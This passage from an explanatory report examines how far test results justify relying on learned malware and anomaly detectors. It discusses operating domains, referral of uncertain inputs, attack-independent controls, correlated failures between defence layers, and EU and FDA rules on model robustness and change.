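| 300 | 1% | 5.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 4.0% |

Running a thousand times as many trials lowers the overall limit by only one percentage point. The trials don't measure v either, and an attacker who finds a novel attack that works can raise v by repeating it.

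The team can justify a broader claim by testing more techniques than by running more trials of the same one. If it runs 300 trials of each of ten techniques instead of 3,000 trials of one, its claim can cover all ten. Testers who try to break the detector can add attacks that aren't in any archive. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. Such tests can't anticipate every attack, but they can help rule out many and leave only those that are too difficult for most attackers.

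### Stating an operating domain

An operating domain is a written description of the conditions in which an operator is prepared to rely on a test result. For the EMBER2024 detector, it might cover files like those submitted to VirusTotal, up to 12 weeks after the training data end. It would exclude files that one to four antivirus products flag, because Joyce and colleagues discarded those. It would also exclude files that attackers have already tried against the detector, because nobody in the test did so.

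Some of these conditions are easy to check. The operator knows the date and the type of file, just as a hospital knows which machine took an X-ray. If such a condition fails, the input is outside the domain, however confident the model is. Statistical evidence is weaker. A very low conformal p-value suggests that an input is unusual for its class, and a classifier that easily separates this month's files from the training files suggests that something has changed.

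Labelled results are the most direct evidence. Suppose the operator expects the detector to miss 1% of attacks and checks it against 300 labelled attacks each month. Three misses would be normal. Eight or more would happen by chance in only about one month in 85, so the operator could decide in advance to stop relying on the detector at eight. But this check covers only attacks that somebody has found and labelled.

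An input that passes all these checks may still be outside the domain. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an input designed to fool a model can come from the same distribution as its training data, and that detecting such inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. An operator also can't tell from the files whether an attacker tested them in advance. The operator can therefore use these checks to decide when to distrust an input, but not to show that an input is safe.

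The operator also needs to decide beforehand what happens to inputs outside the domain. A mail system can hold a strange attachment for an hour with little harm. A hospital can have a doctor read the X-ray without the model. A power station may have to keep running, so its operators might switch to a simpler control program instead of stopping. If people review the doubtful cases, the operator needs a rule for when the queue is full, because letting the overflow through unreviewed would give attackers a reason to fill the queue.

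There is some evidence that referral works in practice. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector refers pages to analysts when its classification is uncertain. Among 4,600 of these pages, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade detection, by fairly simple methods such as cropping or blurring images. The analysts therefore had 46 uncertain pages to review for each altered one. The figures don't show what share of evasion attempts the analysts saw, because the 4,600 would not include altered pages that the detector passed with high confidence.

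### Controls that don't need to recognise the attack

Some security controls limit what any program or user can do, whether or not anyone suspects an attack. They can therefore work against a novel attack on its first day, before any retraining could help. They rest on other assumptions:

| Control | How it protects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each user and program gets only the access it needs, so a hijacked mail program can't read the payroll | Administrators know what access each task needs, and attackers can't get around the limits |
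| Allowlist | Only approved programs can run | Approved programs are harmless and attackers can't misuse them |
| Isolation | Risky files open on a machine with no access to the rest of the network | The barrier has no flaw, and nobody carries an infected file across it |
| Memory-safe code | The programming language prevents a program from reading or writing outside its own data, which removes a common type of flaw | The language's own tools are sound, and the attack doesn't use another type of flaw |
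| Backups | The operator can restore damaged data | The copies predate the damage, attackers can't reach them, and restoring them works |

Most of these assumptions concern the defender's own systems, which the defender can inspect, unlike next year's attacks. An administrator can list who has access to the payroll, or restore a backup to see whether it works. The assumptions can still be wrong, and each control doesn't address some kinds of harm. Backups, for example, don't stop a thief from using data he has already copied.

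An allowlist, like an anomaly detector, treats anything unfamiliar as suspect. But people decide what is normal for an allowlist, so it causes trouble when they are slow to approve new software. If they approve only exact copies of programs, they have to approve every update separately. Approving everything with a trusted publisher's digital signature takes less work, but it lets in malware if an attacker breaks into the publisher's systems and signs the malware there.

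Isolation shows how these controls complement a detector. Suppose a company has 400 machines on one open network, and ransomware costs $10,000 for each machine it reaches. A successful attack that reaches them all costs $4 million. A detector that stops 95% of familiar ransomware reduces the average loss per familiar attack to $200,000. Dividing the network into 20 isolated groups of 20 machines also reduces the loss to $200,000. But if a novel attack gets past the detector, the company loses $4 million on the open network and $200,000 on the divided one. A flaw in the equipment that separates the groups could raise the loss to $4 million again.

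Mathematical proof can make such assumptions safer. Formal verification proves that a program meets a precise specification, and Vassilev and colleagues note its long history in avionics and cryptography. It is expensive, so people in those fields use it mainly where regulations require it. Researchers have also applied it to neural networks, but the methods do not yet scale to the largest models. Detectors are also hard to verify because a proof needs a specification, and nobody has a precise description of all malicious files.

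### When two layers fail together

Operators often put one detector behind another and multiply the miss rates. If an email filter and a detector on each computer both miss 10% of attacks, the product is 1%. This is correct only if the failures are independent. In general,

Pr(both miss) = Pr(first misses) × Pr(second misses, given that the first missed)

Two layers that each miss 10% can together miss anything from 0% to 10%.

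Suppose two detectors face 1,000 attacks, of which 960 are repeats or variants of familiar attacks and 40 are copies of one novel attack. Each detector misses 60 of the familiar attacks (6.25%) and all 40 novel copies, for a total of 100 (10%). Both miss the novel attack because they learned from the same labelled files and it lacks the features they use. If all their misses were independent, about 10 attacks would get past both detectors (1,000 × 0.1²). If their misses are independent only on the familiar attacks, about 4 of those get past both (960 × 0.0625²), along with all 40 novel copies, for a total of about 44.

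A test with familiar attacks would not reveal this. The detectors would appear independent, with a joint miss rate of 0.4%. A third detector trained on the same files would stop nearly all of the remaining 4 familiar attacks but none of the 40 unfamiliar ones.

An allowlist could replace the second detector. If it misses 10% of attacks, whether familiar or novel, it stops 36 of the 40 novel copies and 54 of the 60 familiar attacks that the email filter missed, so 10 get through. The miss rates now multiply because an attack's novelty doesn't affect whether the allowlist stops it. In practice the misses may still be somewhat dependent. An attacker who uses only approved programs gets past the allowlist, and a detector may also classify that activity as ordinary.

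There is good reason to expect learned detectors to fail on the same inputs. Hoffman (2021) warns in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* that models trained in different ways can still pick up the same misleading cues, and that an input that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task. Attackers can exploit this by training a substitute model, finding inputs that fool it and sending those to the real one. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers used a similar method to evade email protection from the security company Proofpoint.

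Hoffman suggests that models may be more robust together if they use different kinds of data. But in the research that Vassilev and colleagues review, an attack on only one kind of input can be enough to cause a mistake in a model that combines several, such as images and text, and researchers have also built attacks on several kinds at once. The operator's best evidence is therefore a count of how many of one layer's missed attacks the other layer stopped. In the example with two detectors, the second misses 44% of what the first let through, not 10%.

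A detector can also be designed to block one kind of attack. Hoffman describes researchers who found that a commercial antivirus program associated certain character sequences with harmless files. Adding such a sequence to malware made the program accept it. A "monotonic" classifier prevents this by counting only signs of malice, so nothing added to a file can make it look safer. Microsoft's antivirus service used three of these models alongside other defences. Monotonic models are less accurate overall, and attackers can still remove suspicious features, but the protection against added content doesn't depend on having seen the attack before.

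### The case for using learned detectors anyway

In the example with 1,000 attacks, a single detector that misses every novel attack still stops 900. Real collections are also mostly familiar malware. In the BODMAS months shown earlier, between 77% and 97% of the malicious files came from families seen in the training period. Simple evasion attempts can also be numerous. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a service that checks identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, in which people wore masks or used pictures and videos of others. The count includes only the attempts ID.me noticed, and a man later got past the service with wigs and fake driving licences as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

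Learned detectors also seem to generalise better than signatures. Snort's old rules detected 17% of the zero-day attacks in Holm's test. A decision tree that Saul and colleagues did not retrain caught 50% to 93% of malware from new families, depending on the month. The comparison is rough because one tool examined network traffic and the other files, and because a new family is often less novel than an attack on an unknown flaw. Hoffman makes a similar argument for learned detectors against malware that rewrites its own code, which signature-based products have difficulty detecting.

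Millions of new malware files appear each day, too many for people to examine by hand. Learned detectors can narrow these down to the cases people have time to examine, if false alarms are rare enough.

Hoffman adds that getting past a classifier is only one of several steps an attacker has to complete. Many laboratory attacks on malware classifiers produce malware that no longer works or that another tool catches. This is why vendors who use learned models in limited roles, alongside other tools, generally don't consider such attacks a serious threat. His paper doesn't measure losses, but its argument supports relying on a detector as one part of a defence.

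The share of harm a detector prevents depends on how much damage the missed attacks do. If each novel attack in the example did 100 times as much damage as a familiar one, stopping 900 familiar attacks would prevent only 18% of the total damage. An operator can reasonably rely on a detector to reduce the number of incidents. But if a single missed attack would cause a loss the organisation could not recover from, the organisation also needs a control that works without recognising the attack.

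### What official documents require or advise

The NIST taxonomy is voluntary and has no legal force. Vassilev and colleagues let each organisation decide how much risk to accept. They conclude, however, that many defences are supported by experiments but have no guarantees, and that organisations may need measures beyond adversarial testing when they trust models with important decisions. NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, according to a notice on an Auburn University mailing list. The OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a May 2026 entry in a directory of AI policies, still listed the March 2025 edition.

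Article 15 of the EU AI Act will set binding requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include AI used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but sets no numerical minimum. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. Providers can achieve robustness partly through backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must take measures against corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs.

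These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were late. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

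Systems already on the market when these requirements take effect for their category must meet them only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using a credit model that dates from early 2027 without meeting Article 15, as long as nobody significantly redesigns it. This holds even if the applicants and the economy change a great deal, because a shift in the data does not count as a change in design.

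The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses changes to models more directly. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell an AI-enabled device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes can still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

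The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a statute authorises these plans, but the FDA's August 2025 guidance is not binding. *The AI in SaMD Trifecta*, an April 2026 note from the law firm Maynard Nexsen, still treats that guidance as part of the FDA's current framework.

For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm could plan to retrain it on each new hospital's records and release the result only if it passes a fixed test on later patients from that hospital. This would suit the differences between hospitals that caused trouble for earlier models. But the manufacturer has to describe the changes in advance, so a plan helps most with the kinds of change it has foreseen. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on research that found most makers of AI-enabled devices did not use such plans from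 2023 to 2025. Without a plan, patients may have to wait longer for an improved model if the change requires FDA review.
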